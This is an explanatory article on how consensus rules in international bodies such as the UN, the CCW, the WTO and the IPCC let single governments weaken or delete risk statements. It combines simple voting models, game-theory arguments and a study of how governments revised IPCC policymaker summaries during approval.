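# How Consensus Decision Rules Shape International Statements About Risk

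## What does it mean to adopt a text by consensus?

Governments in international organisations usually adopt joint texts by consensus. A text passes by consensus when the chair of the meeting puts it forward and no government formally objects. There is no vote, and a government can let a text through even if it dislikes part of it. Food standards, health resolutions and the short versions of climate assessments mostly pass this way. Many contain risk statements, which are sentences about whether something may cause harm, how likely or severe the harm is, or what causes it. Because one objection can stop a whole text, every government at the meeting has some power over every sentence.

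A small example comes from Geneva in December 2021, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs, met to review how the treaty was working. Their draft final document referred to the humanitarian harm caused by cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives. By the end of the last day the reference was gone. The disarmament campaigner Ray Acheson, in *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia*, blames Russia for the removal and reports that its delegates kept answering that their position had not changed. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed the consensus rule for the same conference's lack of progress on incendiary and autonomous weapons. Neither source is neutral, but the consensus rule let Russia block the reference by refusing it, without having to show that it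 was wrong.

### Consensus, unanimity and votes

The UN Office of Legal Affairs, which advises UN bodies on their rules, has repeatedly told them that "consensus" has no authoritative definition. UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on international trade law, collected the office's opinions in a note on its working methods. According to those opinions, consensus in UN practice means adopting a decision without a formal objection and without a vote. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines it more briefly as "the absence of any formal objection". A government can therefore put its criticism of a text on record without blocking the text. In 1987, for example, France recorded its view that a draft convention on bills of exchange had shortcomings but let UNCITRAL recommend it.

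Strict unanimity requires more than consensus, since every member must vote in favour. UN documents also use the word "unanimity" loosely for a vote in which nobody votes against. A majority rule requires much less than consensus. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the General Assembly* (2025), most questions need a simple majority, and important ones, such as recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds. Abstentions do not count, so an ordinary resolution with 60 votes for, 50 against and 80 abstentions would pass.

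A fallback vote, which the rules allow once efforts at consensus have failed, is a middle option between consensus and majority rule. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) describes how it works at the review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The president must first conclude that all efforts at consensus have failed, then wait 48 hours. Two thirds of the states present and voting can then adopt a text, provided that they make up a majority of all the states taking part. No review conference has adopted a decision this way.

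Many bodies that seem to work only by consensus can still hold votes. The legal office advises that members keep their right to a vote unless the rules formally limit the body to consensus, which is rare. If one state asks for a vote, the body must hold it, even if the majority objects. The office also advises that a decision has the same legal force whether it is adopted by consensus or by vote.

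It is not settled whether one objection always blocks consensus. DIPublico's legal commentary *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* describes two cases with opposite outcomes. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the draft Arms Trade Treaty, and the conference president ruled that there was no consensus. The General Assembly adopted the treaty a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, the president, Patricia Espinosa, overruled Bolivia's express objection and declared consensus to loud applause. Presiding officers have also declared decisions adopted while delegations were still asking to speak. According to the glossary of InforMEA, a portal on environmental treaties, the presiding officer judges whether there is consensus by a "subjective assessment of the sense of the meeting". Delegates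 usually assume, however, that one formal objection is enough to block consensus, and they bargain accordingly.

### From zero draft to adoption

Negotiation starts from a zero draft, the first full text that negotiators receive. Readers can compare later versions with it. In the General Assembly, one member state usually writes and sponsors the first text, according to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to Assembly procedure. Elsewhere, a chair, a secretariat or a group of experts may write it.

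Little of a draft is usually new. Drafters copy agreed language, which is wording that states have already accepted in an earlier text, because it should not need to be negotiated again. Ebo and Prizeman, who both work in the UN's disarmament office, note that delegations fall back on agreed language when they cannot agree on anything more ambitious. They also note that agreement on wording can lapse, since some states now reject language on nuclear disarmament that they once accepted. In a risk statement, agreed language protects an old warning from attack, but it also ties the new text to what governments were willing to accept years earlier, whatever researchers have found since.

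Delegations then work through the draft and put square brackets around words they do not yet accept. A disputed sentence might read "exposure [causes] [may contribute to] illness", with different delegations supporting each option. Brackets can remain after the meeting ends. In 1972, UNCITRAL could not agree on parts of a draft convention on time limits for legal claims in international sales. It had the right to vote on them, but it left them in brackets for a diplomatic conference to settle.

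Near the deadline, the chair usually offers a compromise to replace the text still in brackets, often as a single package. When it is a package, a delegation that reopens one sentence risks losing the sentences it has won elsewhere. The chair's text has no authority of its own. For example, Tim Caughley of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research argued on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) that a chair's draft on cluster munitions had only the status of a working paper.

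Many chairs test the compromise with a silence procedure. They circulate the text with a deadline, and it is adopted unless someone objects in time. The General Assembly adopted a formal version of this procedure in March 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting in person, and set the minimum period at 72 hours. If a delegation objects, or "breaks silence," talks reopen. A delegation that stays silent because it has no instructions from its capital, or has not read the text closely, counts as consenting.

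At the formal meeting, the chair asks whether anyone objects and, if no one does, declares the text adopted. Governments may then explain their positions. In 2013 France, speaking also for the United Kingdom, joined consensus on a resolution about disarmament and development and then questioned its claim of a "symbiotic relationship" between the two. A state can go further by disassociating itself from part of a text. This puts on record that it does not accept that part, although it has not blocked the text. The United States did this in July 2025 with four paragraphs of a UN report on the security of information technology, partly over references to gender, and the report was still adopted by consensus.

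Governments that want stronger warnings use the same device. According to the minutes of the 2006 CCW Review Conference, one delegation did not oppose the conference's decision on explosive remnants of war, the unexploded shells and bombs that fighting leaves behind. But it "did not join the consensus" because it thought the text dealt inadequately with humanitarian concerns. Such statements don't change the adopted text, but they can reduce its later value. Ebo and Prizeman observe that negotiators are less likely to treat wording as agreed language once a state has disassociated itself from it.

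A single adoption can combine several of these methods. In September 2024, Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging UN declaration. The African Group moved that the General Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion carried by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote, and Russia distanced itself from it.

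### Written rules and usual practice

The table compares what six bodies are allowed to do with what they usually do. The World Health Assembly governs the World Health Organization (WHO), the Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air travel. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments.

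| Body | Formal rule | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Simple majority of those voting for or against; two thirds on important questions | Consensus on roughly 80% of resolutions; frequent votes on disarmament |
| World Health Assembly | Two thirds on important questions, including treaties; otherwise a simple majority | Consensus, with occasional votes, mostly on political disputes |
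| Codex Commission | Every effort at consensus on food standards; a majority vote if that fails | Consensus, with rare votes on standards |
| ICAO Council and Assembly | Council: majority of its members, two thirds for safety standards. Assembly: majority of votes cast | Mostly consensus outside elections and disputes between states |
| CCW | Decisions "in accordance with Article 8" of the treaty; no mention of consensus | Consensus on everything of substance |
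| IPCC | Best endeavours to reach consensus; for reports, no fallback vote | Consensus, with governments approving summaries line by line |

The General Assembly adopts 80% of its resolutions by consensus, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, but the share varies widely by subject. In the Assembly's 2025 session, by Ebo and Prizeman's count, the committee on disarmament voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted. The committees on economic, budgetary and legal matters seldom vote. The founding treaties of WHO and ICAO, the WHO Constitution and the Chicago Convention, set the majorities those bodies need when they vote. The Codex Alimentarius Commission once had to hold a roll-call vote on changing its voting rule to make consensus easier to reach. An earlier session had failed to adopt the change because too few members were present.

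The CCW is the strangest case because its governments treat consensus as a legal requirement, though its rules do not quite establish one. Rule 34 of the CCW Review Conference's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refers all decisions to Article 8 of the treaty. Article 8 provides that states shall adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and states had adopted the convention itself by consensus in 1980. Caughley accepted that new protocols need consensus but argued that lesser decisions do not. According to Caughley, some governments went along with consensus in 1980 only because they disagreed little about the text, and they never conceded the principle. In practice, governments have used consensus for lesser decisions too, including in the talks on autonomous weapons that ran into 2026. Even opening a meeting can depend on every government's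 consent. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure that November only if the parties restricted observers, so the parties met informally.

When the IPCC cannot reach consensus on a procedural question, it follows the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization. When it cannot reach consensus on a report, the panel's principles provide that members explain their differing views, which are recorded on request. Scientific disagreements belong in the scientific document, and disagreements over policy or procedure belong in the report of the session. ENSSER (2025), a network of scientists, published slides by the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, that show the principle is still in force.

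The UN's guide to Assembly procedure explains how the possibility of a vote can affect what governments accept, even when nobody expects to hold one. The sponsors of a text make concessions to win consensus. If one delegation holds out for too much, the others may call a vote, and a majority that can win it no longer needs those concessions. Delegations that gained from them could then lose what they gained, so they press the holdout to settle. Where rules or customs exclude voting, the holdout has a veto, and only isolation and its own wish for some result restrain it. Caughley wrote that the option to vote "concentrates the minds of negotiators" and raises the level of the final compromise.

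The threat of a vote works only if governments believe it. Most parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty think that a text passed over objections would be politically weak, so the threat puts little pressure on anyone. The treaty's 2015 and 2022 review conferences both ended without a substantive text. At the UN's 2018 conference on the illicit trade in small arms, two states objected to paragraphs that mentioned ammunition. The conference broke with years of practice and voted on those paragraphs, then passed the whole document by 98 votes to none. Later meetings went back to consensus.

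### How negotiation changes a risk statement

A hypothetical zero draft contains the sentence "Compound X in drinking water causes kidney cancer, about one extra case for every 10,000 people who drink it all their lives." Negotiators can change this sentence in seven ways.

| Change | What the reader finds afterwards |
|---|---|
| Deletion | No sentence about compound X |
| Hedging | "Compound X in drinking water may, in some circumstances, contribute to kidney cancer." |
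| Vaguer substitute | "Compound X in drinking water raises health concerns." |
| Added counterweight | The original sentence, followed by "Compound X is also important to farming and employment." |
| Removal of numbers | "Compound X in drinking water causes kidney cancer." |
| Relocation | The original sentence, but in an annex, a longer technical report or a chair's summary |
| No text at all | No adopted document |

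In a chair's summary, the chair gives an account of a meeting on their own responsibility, without negotiating the text. The summary can preserve a warning word for word, but no government has agreed to the summary.

Some of these changes may be improvements. Dilution is a change that makes a risk statement weaker, vaguer or less usable than the evidence supports. "May contribute" corrects the draft if the studies of compound X are few and conflicting, but dilutes it if twenty good studies agree. Distinguishing correction from dilution therefore requires checking the evidence as well as comparing the drafts. Counterweights are harder to judge, because they leave the warning's wording intact and the added sentence may be true.

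Failing to adopt any text is the most severe outcome, because even the undisputed statements are lost. At the 2022 NPT conference, Russia blocked consensus on the final day over language about Ukraine, so the conference adopted no substantive document.

Drafts also give an incomplete account of who changed what. A zero draft does not show which warnings its writers left out because they expected an objection. Later versions often show that words were removed but not who asked for the removal. Ebo and Prizeman point out that even when one delegation objects in public, others that share its view can "hide behind" it and let it appear to be alone.

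## Why might a veto weaken a warning, and when does it not?

Drafts rarely show who weakened a warning, so it helps to work out in theory how a veto should affect one. A common starting point is the political scientist Arild Underdal's argument, in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic, that when states can act only by agreement, they will do no more than the least enthusiastic of them accepts. Political scientists call this the law of the least ambitious program.

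*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) sets out the three assumptions of Underdal's law. A decision needs the consent of every state it applies to, states judge options by their expected consequences, and each state cares only about its own gains and losses. Suppose nine states want to halve a fish catch and a tenth will accept a cut of only 5%. If the agreement cannot work without the tenth state, under the law the cut will be 5%. Underdal accepted that arguments, payments or political pressure can move a reluctant state, and in 1998 narrowed the law to "pivotal" states, those an agreement cannot do without. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, entered into force although the United States had repudiated it.

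The assumption about consent fits practice better than the written rules suggest. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of environmental regimes in which the formal rules required unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, but states used one or the other in 79%.

Unlike a fishing quota, a warning obliges nobody to do anything, but it can still harm a state's interests. A statement that compound X causes kidney cancer may reduce a producer's exports, help injured people sue, or be reused as agreed language in a later, stricter text. A government that expects such losses has a reason to object, whatever it thinks of the evidence.

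### The least willing of 193 states

A simple model shows how much the decision rule could matter. The strength of a warning runs from 0 (no warning) to 1 (the full warning in the zero draft). Each of the UN's 193 member states has a limit, the strongest wording it will accept. The limits are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

Under consensus, the text can be no stronger than the lowest limit among the states. On average, 193 random limits divide the scale into 194 equal gaps, so the lowest lies at 1/194, or about 0.005. A two-thirds majority needs 129 states, so the text can rise to the 65th lowest limit, which averages 65/194, or about 0.34. A simple majority needs 97 states, so the text can rise to the 97th lowest limit, which averages 97/194, or half.

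| Rule | Average strength of the strongest text that can pass |
|---|---|
| Consensus of 193 states | 0.005 |
| Consensus after the ten most reluctant states opt out | 0.06 |
| Two-thirds majority | 0.34 |
| Simple majority | 0.5 |

Letting ten states opt out strengthens the text only slightly because the eleventh most reluctant state is still near the bottom of the scale. For consensus to match a simple majority, 96 states would have to leave. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, called Underdal's law "properly pessimistic" and proposed limiting key climate agreements to the countries that matter most. In the model, choosing the members matters more than reducing their number, since going from 193 states to 20 randomly selected states raises the text only to 1/21, about 0.05.

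The near-zero result depends on the assumption that some states will accept almost nothing. If no state's limit is below 0.3, the consensus text is slightly stronger than 0.3. The result also depends on states setting their limits independently. If the 193 states acted as ten blocs, each with a single limit, the average strength of the text would be 1/11, or about 0.09. The model is therefore better for comparing rules than for predicting how strong any actual text will be.

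### Why real texts are stronger

Real consensus texts do contain warnings, partly because a delegation that blocks alone may anger its allies, lose support on other matters or attract bad publicity. Suppose every state would accept a text up to 0.4 above its limit to avoid these consequences. The text can then be 0.4 above the lowest limit, and its average strength rises from 0.005 to about 0.4.

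Hovi and Sprinz describe a case in which a government with a veto made concessions. In the 1980s, European Community governments were negotiating a directive on large combustion plants under unanimity, and the United Kingdom was the least ambitious. Other governments compensated Britain's former partners, which left Britain isolated, and it eventually gave ground.

Countries can also become more willing to block. The World Trade Organization (WTO) inherited consensus decision-making from its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), along with an expectation that members would block only to protect a vital national interest. *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025), by a former chair of the WTO's appeals body, describes how far members have moved from that expectation. In 2024 India stopped the WTO from incorporating an investment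 agreement that 126 members had negotiated, although it would have placed no obligations on India. In April 2025 Colombia proposed, on behalf of 130 members, to start appointing appeals judges, and the United States blocked the proposal for the 86th time.

Singapore, Switzerland, Norway and six other members responded to the 2024 dispute by proposing "responsible consensus", under which members would keep the veto but promise to be flexible and to negotiate on the basis of facts and evidence. The African, Caribbean and Pacific countries opposed any such condition because they see the veto as protection for the smallest and poorest members. According to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026), Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, still described the talks as stuck that October. In the model, if a text's strength depends on a penalty of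 0.4 for blocking, that strength falls back to 0.005 once the penalty is removed.

Blocking consensus is also harder for some states than for others. *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (Steinberg 2002), a study of consensus in the GATT and the WTO, distinguishes two kinds of bargaining. In law-based bargaining, states rely on their equal formal rights, and the results are roughly balanced and leave members better off. In power-based bargaining, strong states use advantages that the rules do not mention, "invisibly weighting the process", and the results can leave some members worse off. Members began rounds of trade talks with law-based bargaining and closed them with power-based bargaining. The European Community and the United States dominated the agenda.

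Steinberg also explains why powerful states keep a rule that gives everyone a veto. Consensus talks give them information they use to set the agenda, while members remain formally equal. O'Hara (2022), in *Consensus and Diversity in the World Trade Organization*, adds that poorer states find it hard to maintain an objection because blocking can hurt them politically and economically. Much of the bargaining in the Uruguay Round, the 1986–1993 talks that created the WTO, took place in small "Green Room" meetings that excluded most members.

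The model's result changes when states have unequal power. If five states can block without penalty and the other 188 face a penalty of 0.4, the text's average strength is about 0.16, and one of the five sets the strength in roughly nine cases out of ten. A warning should therefore lose more strength when the hazard comes from a powerful state's industry than when it comes from a small state's.

#### Packages, chairs and defaults

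Package deals can produce a stronger warning than the most reluctant state would otherwise accept. A state with a limit of 0.1 will accept a warning of 0.4 if the rest of the package is worth at least 0.3 to it. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the Europeans insisted that states accept all the proposed agreements or none. But packages can also remove warnings, because a state that wants strong wording on compound X may give it up in return for money or a paragraph on another subject. Packages help a warning most when its supporters care about it more than its opponents do.

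The chair can influence the wording through the order and timing of proposals. Hovi and Sprinz show this with two states that must both agree. In the case of a warning, suppose one state prefers strong wording and the other prefers mild wording, but each would rather have either version than no text. If the chair proposes the strong version first, the state that prefers mild wording can safely reject it, because the other state will then accept the mild version. If the chair proposes the mild version first, the state that prefers strong wording can likewise reject it and get the strong version.

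This works only if the state that prefers mild wording really would accept strong wording rather than have no statement, and the others know it. A late compromise text from the chair works in a similar way, because there is no time for a second version. The chair can strengthen the text only as far as the most reluctant state will accept, and a chair who mainly wants a successful meeting may settle for much weaker wording.

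A veto's effect also depends on what happens when states fail to agree. Underdal's law assumes that they then go their own way. Hovi and Sprinz point out that an existing arrangement often continues instead, in which case a veto protects whatever is already in force. At a conference on the European Union's treaties in 1996 and 1997, the United Kingdom proposed limiting the effects of the European Court of Justice's rulings, but the proposals failed because they needed unanimous support. A veto likewise protects a warning in a food standard that stays in force until members change it.

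A text that expires has no such protection. In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software, and they had renewed the ban ever since. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that the ban expired on 30 March 2026 because some members blocked a renewal that had broad support. According to Bloomberg's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026), members disagreed over how long the extension should last.

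States have little reason to veto a severe statement that has no consequences for them. "Contaminated water can kill", for example, accuses no government and requires no spending. What a state will accept therefore depends on how a sentence would affect it, not only on how strong the wording is. Previously agreed language can be just as easy to accept. In *A Theory of Boilerplate in International Agreements*, Waibel notes that settled language may save effort and make the law more certain, but may also have a "dark side". In private contracts, for example, companies use standard terms to gain advantages over consumers. In a warning, the danger is that an old, uncontroversial sentence replaces a new one that would inform readers.

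### One sentence at a time

Negotiators often work on single sentences, and a sentence that almost every state finds acceptable can still be likely to change. Suppose each of 193 states has a 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence, independently of the others. The sentence stays unchanged only if nobody objects, which has a probability of 0.99^193, or about 14%. If each state's chance of objecting is 0.1%, the probability rises to about 82%.

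Long warnings are more vulnerable to a veto than short ones. Even at 0.1%, a passage of ten such sentences has only about a 14% chance of surviving intact. A drafter who expects this has a reason to write fewer, safer sentences in the zero draft.

Treating each state's objections as independent exaggerates the losses when states object together. If all 193 states objected to the same 1% of sentences, the other 99% would survive. Many delegations also follow a bloc or do not read every sentence closely. If only 40 states check the text, and each independently has a 1% chance of objecting to any given sentence, about 67% of sentences survive. The number of independent, attentive objectors therefore matters more than the number of members.

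### What a reader can infer

Readers usually see only the adopted text, and what they can learn from it about a hazard depends on how the most reluctant state behaves. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 possible hazards are serious, and that the evidence is strong for those 300 and weak for the rest.

First suppose that the reluctant state responds to evidence, letting a warning through 80% of the time when the evidence is strong and 20% of the time when it is weak. It then passes 240 warnings about serious hazards and 140 about the others. A reader who sees a warning should raise the probability that the hazard is serious from 0.3 to 240/380, or about 0.63. A reader who learns that the state removed the warning should lower it to about 0.10.

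A state might instead block warnings almost regardless of the evidence, passing 10% when it is strong and 5% when it is weak. It would then block 270 warnings about serious hazards and 665 about the others. When no warning appears, the probability of a serious hazard is 270/935, or about 0.29, which is almost unchanged, so it would be a mistake to take the silence as reassurance. The few warnings that pass raise the probability to 0.46.

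Threats and concessions from other states make a warning more likely to appear but less informative. If they lead the reluctant state to accept 90% of warnings when the evidence is strong and 80% when it is weak, a warning raises the probability that the evidence is strong only to 0.33. Readers learn most from a warning when a state that will lose from it could easily have blocked it but didn't.

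#### Why a text may be vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, explain why a party that knows more than its audience may report only a range. In their model, a sender knows the truth and a receiver acts on the sender's message, but the two want somewhat different actions. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the proof of the main theorem and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

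In a simple example, a government knows how severe a hazard is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. It wants the public to react as if the severity were 0.1 lower than it is. If people believed exact figures, the government would subtract 0.1 from each one. People would learn to add it back, the government would subtract more, and exact figures would soon be uninformative.

Two broad messages can still be believable, "limited" for severity below 0.7 and "serious" for anything above. People who hear "limited" assume the average of that range, 0.35, and people who hear "serious" assume 0.85. At a severity of exactly 0.7, the government wants people to assume 0.6, which is midway between 0.35 and 0.85, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Above 0.7 it prefers to send "serious", and below 0.7 it prefers "limited", so it has no reason to lie.

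If the government wants people to assume a figure only 0.02 too low, they can believe a message that places the true figure in one of up to five ranges. If it wants them to assume a figure at least 0.25 too low, no message is believable. Crawford and Sobel conclude more generally that messages carry more information when the two sides' preferences are closer.

The result applies only loosely to a negotiated text, which has many senders, some of whom want readers to worry more and some less. It still shows that conflicting interests can produce vague wording even when the evidence is precise. A reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether conflicting interests or imprecise evidence made the text vague.

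Vague wording may also change what governments do afterwards. Linos and Pegram (2016) note in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* that negotiators make disputed provisions vague or add options and caveats, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the wording from that of the dispute. They therefore studied an agreement that states had almost no opportunity to dilute. They found that firm standards could change states' behaviour even in a non-binding text, and they warn that weak recommendations on disputed items will at best not help.

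Vague wording may not even win support. *Agree to Disagree* (Kassab and Zaki, 2020) found that countries had less incentive to ratify vague environmental agreements, and that the vague agreements they did ratify were associated with higher carbon dioxide emissions. Both studies concern commitments, so they are only indirect evidence about risk statements.

#### Whether silence means agreement

A sentence that 193 governments approved may not have been checked by all 193. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) gives a reason, based on juries that must be unanimous to convict. One juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start and that each of twelve jurors has a private impression that is right 80% of the time. If one juror has an impression of innocence and the other eleven vote according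 to their own impressions, that juror's vote matters only when all eleven impressions point to guilt. The odds of guilt are then more than a million to one, so the juror should vote guilty despite the impression of innocence.

When jurors set aside their own doubts because they assume the others favor conviction, a unanimous verdict contains less information than it seems to. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may convict an innocent person more often. A delegation may likewise doubt a sentence but let it pass because 192 others, some with better experts, have not objected. A weak claim could then survive because everyone relied on someone else to check it.

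The argument has limits. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* defends unanimity when jurors can talk to one another and a trial can end without a verdict. Diplomats also talk, and conferences can fail, so Coughlan's version is closer to negotiation than the original argument. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* reports tests with groups of three or six people. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own information, as the theory predicts, but the groups' decisions fit the theory less well. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity encourages discussion less than some people have thought.

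Jurors in these models also largely share the goal of a correct verdict, while states that dispute a warning have different interests. The jury argument probably applies best to technical sentences that few governments care about. When a warning threatens some government's industry, conflicting interests are the more likely problem.

### Predictions

The theory gives several predictions that drafts and adopted texts can test, whether the subject is food, climate or artificial intelligence.

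- **Blame goes first.** A sentence that names a country, or makes it easy to identify one, imposes a cost on a government that can block it. "Smelters in country Y poison rivers" should disappear before "smelters can poison rivers".
- **Costly sentences go early, even if they blame nobody.** These include warnings that imply new spending, legal liability or lost trade. If they survive as often as costless ones, expected losses do not explain the pattern.
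- **Numbers go before words.** A state can reject "one extra case for every 10,000 people" because it thinks the figure is too high or too low. States on both sides can accept "some people will become ill".
- **General statements of hazard survive.** They should be easiest to keep when drafters can copy them from agreed language, so a text may repeat that a hazard is serious while losing any new detail about it.
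- **Dilution is heavier where blocking is cheap.** Warnings should lose more when a powerful state objects, when several states share the objection, or when there is no credible fallback vote. Warnings already in force should be harder to weaken.
- **Disputes end in silence whichever way the warning points.** A sentence saying that compound X is safe needs the same consent as one saying that it is dangerous, so governments that want to restrict it can block reassurance, as in some Codex disputes over statements of safety. If texts regularly lose warnings but keep reassurances, the veto alone cannot explain it, and the more likely cause is that the states with the most power want reassurance.

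## What do governments change when they approve climate summaries line by line?

The IPCC's climate summaries are a good test of these predictions because the panel publishes the drafts it sent out for review, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies after it accepts a report. Reporters also follow the sessions in which governments settle the wording.

### From draft to approved summary

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to cut emissions. Each group's scientists write a full report of more than 1,000 pages and a summary for policymakers of about 30. A synthesis report, with its own summary, then combines the findings of all three.

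Under the IPCC's (2013) procedures, governments "approve" a summary, which means they discuss and agree on every line. They only "accept" the underlying report, which means they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not debated it line by line.

Governments influence the report long before the approval session. They first agree on its outline, and some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" even at that stage, according to De Pryck in *Governmental Approval*. They comment on the second draft of the report and its summary, and later send written comments on the revised summary. The authors then have roughly two weeks to rewrite the summary, according to Hughes in *The Politics of Approval*.

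At the session, staff project the summary on a screen and the chair opens it for comment one piece at a time. Authors sit on the podium, explain the evidence and say whether a proposed change fits the underlying report. If a few delegations still object, the chair sends them to a "huddle", an informal talk at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many object, the chair sets up a contact group, a formal side meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The wording then returns to the full session, where a delegation that missed the side meeting can reopen it. If the disagreement continues, governments can record it or delete the sentence.

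The lead authors have no formal veto. The procedures require a summary to be consistent with the underlying report, but provide only that the lead authors "should be consulted" about this. In practice, De Pryck writes, governments cannot change a statement without the authors' consent, because the panel would face severe criticism if they did. Authors also choose the terms that express confidence in a finding. When Ecuador questioned one of these terms in 2023, the panel's chair, Hoesung Lee, replied that the choice belonged to the authors, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023).

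These rules protect a summary better against false statements than against omissions. Authors can reject a sentence that contradicts their report, but governments can delete a true sentence or make it vaguer without creating a contradiction. The authors' last resort is to threaten to resign. In 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the summary of the synthesis report. John Broome, a philosopher among the authors, recalled that delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" once authors made that threat, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

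Because the summary and the underlying report must be consistent, authors may also have to edit the report's chapters to match the summary after governments approve it. They must list those edits in writing.

A dissatisfied government has the right to have its differing view recorded, which gives it an alternative to blocking approval. *Aspiring to consensus*, a set of slides by the IPCC's current chair (Skea, 2025), shows two examples from the 2007 summary on cutting emissions. In one footnote, Austria "could not agree" with a sentence about nuclear power, and in another, Tuvalu had difficulties with a reference to "low costs".

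Delegates dislike seeing their country named in a summary and usually ask to put their reservations in the minutes instead. That reluctance can help keep a warning in the text. At a 1995 session, Saudi Arabia objected to wording that a contact group had agreed on in its absence, but withdrew the objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

### What changed in eight summaries

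In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) made the first comprehensive comparison of drafts and final texts. They studied all eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth (2007) and fifth (2013–14) assessments, one per working group and one for the synthesis report in each. They compared the draft of each summary that governments received for written comment with the version that governments approved.

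All eight summaries grew longer during approval, even excluding words in figures and tables. In the fourth assessment, the average length rose from 5,572 to 7,270 words, with increases ranging from 17% for the summary on impacts to 53% for the one on cutting emissions. In the fifth, the average rose from 8,309 to 10,518 words, with increases ranging from 20% for the summary on physical science to 35% for the synthesis report.

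Mach and colleagues also divided the number of words deleted from each summary by the number added. The ratio was 0.17 or less in six summaries, but it was 0.47 in the 2007 summary on impacts and 0.33 in the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, both approved in unusually tense sessions. They could not tell whether the tension caused the deletions or whether authors had rewritten so much before the session that governments became irritable.

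The researchers then measured politically sensitive passages from the fifth assessment. Two of these passages concern Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which sets the aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate.

| Passage | Words in draft | Words in final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| Natural variation and the warming "hiatus" | 54 | 128 | +137% |
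| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Box on Article 2, impacts summary | 445 | 593 | +33% |
| Box on Article 2, synthesis summary | 156 | 0 | −100% |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions | 677 | 233 | −66% |

Disputed passages usually grew. *Changing climate change* recounts that the passage on cumulative emissions nearly doubled in length despite opposition from China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. But when governments could not agree at all, passages shrank sharply or disappeared. The two boxes on Article 2 changed length in opposite directions within the same year, so the subject alone did not decide the result. Mach and colleagues attribute some of the difference between sessions to how the scientists who chaired them ran them.

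#### Who made the changes, and why

The researchers catalogued every change to one summary, the 2014 one on impacts. Mach assigned each change one or two of 11 purposes, such as clarity or scientific rigour. Freeman checked the assignments, and the two worked through their disagreements. They counted changes at the smallest practical scale, so two edits made to one sentence for different reasons counted as two.

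There were 886 changes. Authors made 598 of them before the session, while answering governments' written comments. The other 288 came during the session and produced 46% of the growth in length. The purposes differed too:

| Purpose | Share of authors' purposes before the session | Share of purposes during the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Comprehensive examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
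| Relevance to policy | 6% | 15% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |

The category "degree of qualification," which sounds closest to hedging, was small at both stages. Governments in the room mostly wanted more examples and clearer implications for policy. They readily approved three long tables, perhaps because authors could easily add the examples governments asked for.

#### Readability

Approval had mixed effects on readability. Scores on a common formula based on sentence and word length improved in four summaries and worsened in the other four. Mach and colleagues also used software that measures five other features of a text. After approval, words and ideas were more closely connected in seven of the eight summaries, and five summaries used more concrete words. Only three had simpler sentence structure.

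On several measures, the approved summaries were as readable as professionally edited ones from the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment. Their main weakness was abstract wording and jargon. An earlier study had found that approval often makes summaries harder to read. Mach and colleagues attributed the different result to the earlier study's inconsistent treatment of references, figures and tables.

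*Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on the experience of a former IPCC lead author, suggests that repeated rounds of comments may cause authors to avoid clear statements. If they do this while writing the draft, governments receive a text that is already less clear, and comparing it with the approved version will miss that loss.

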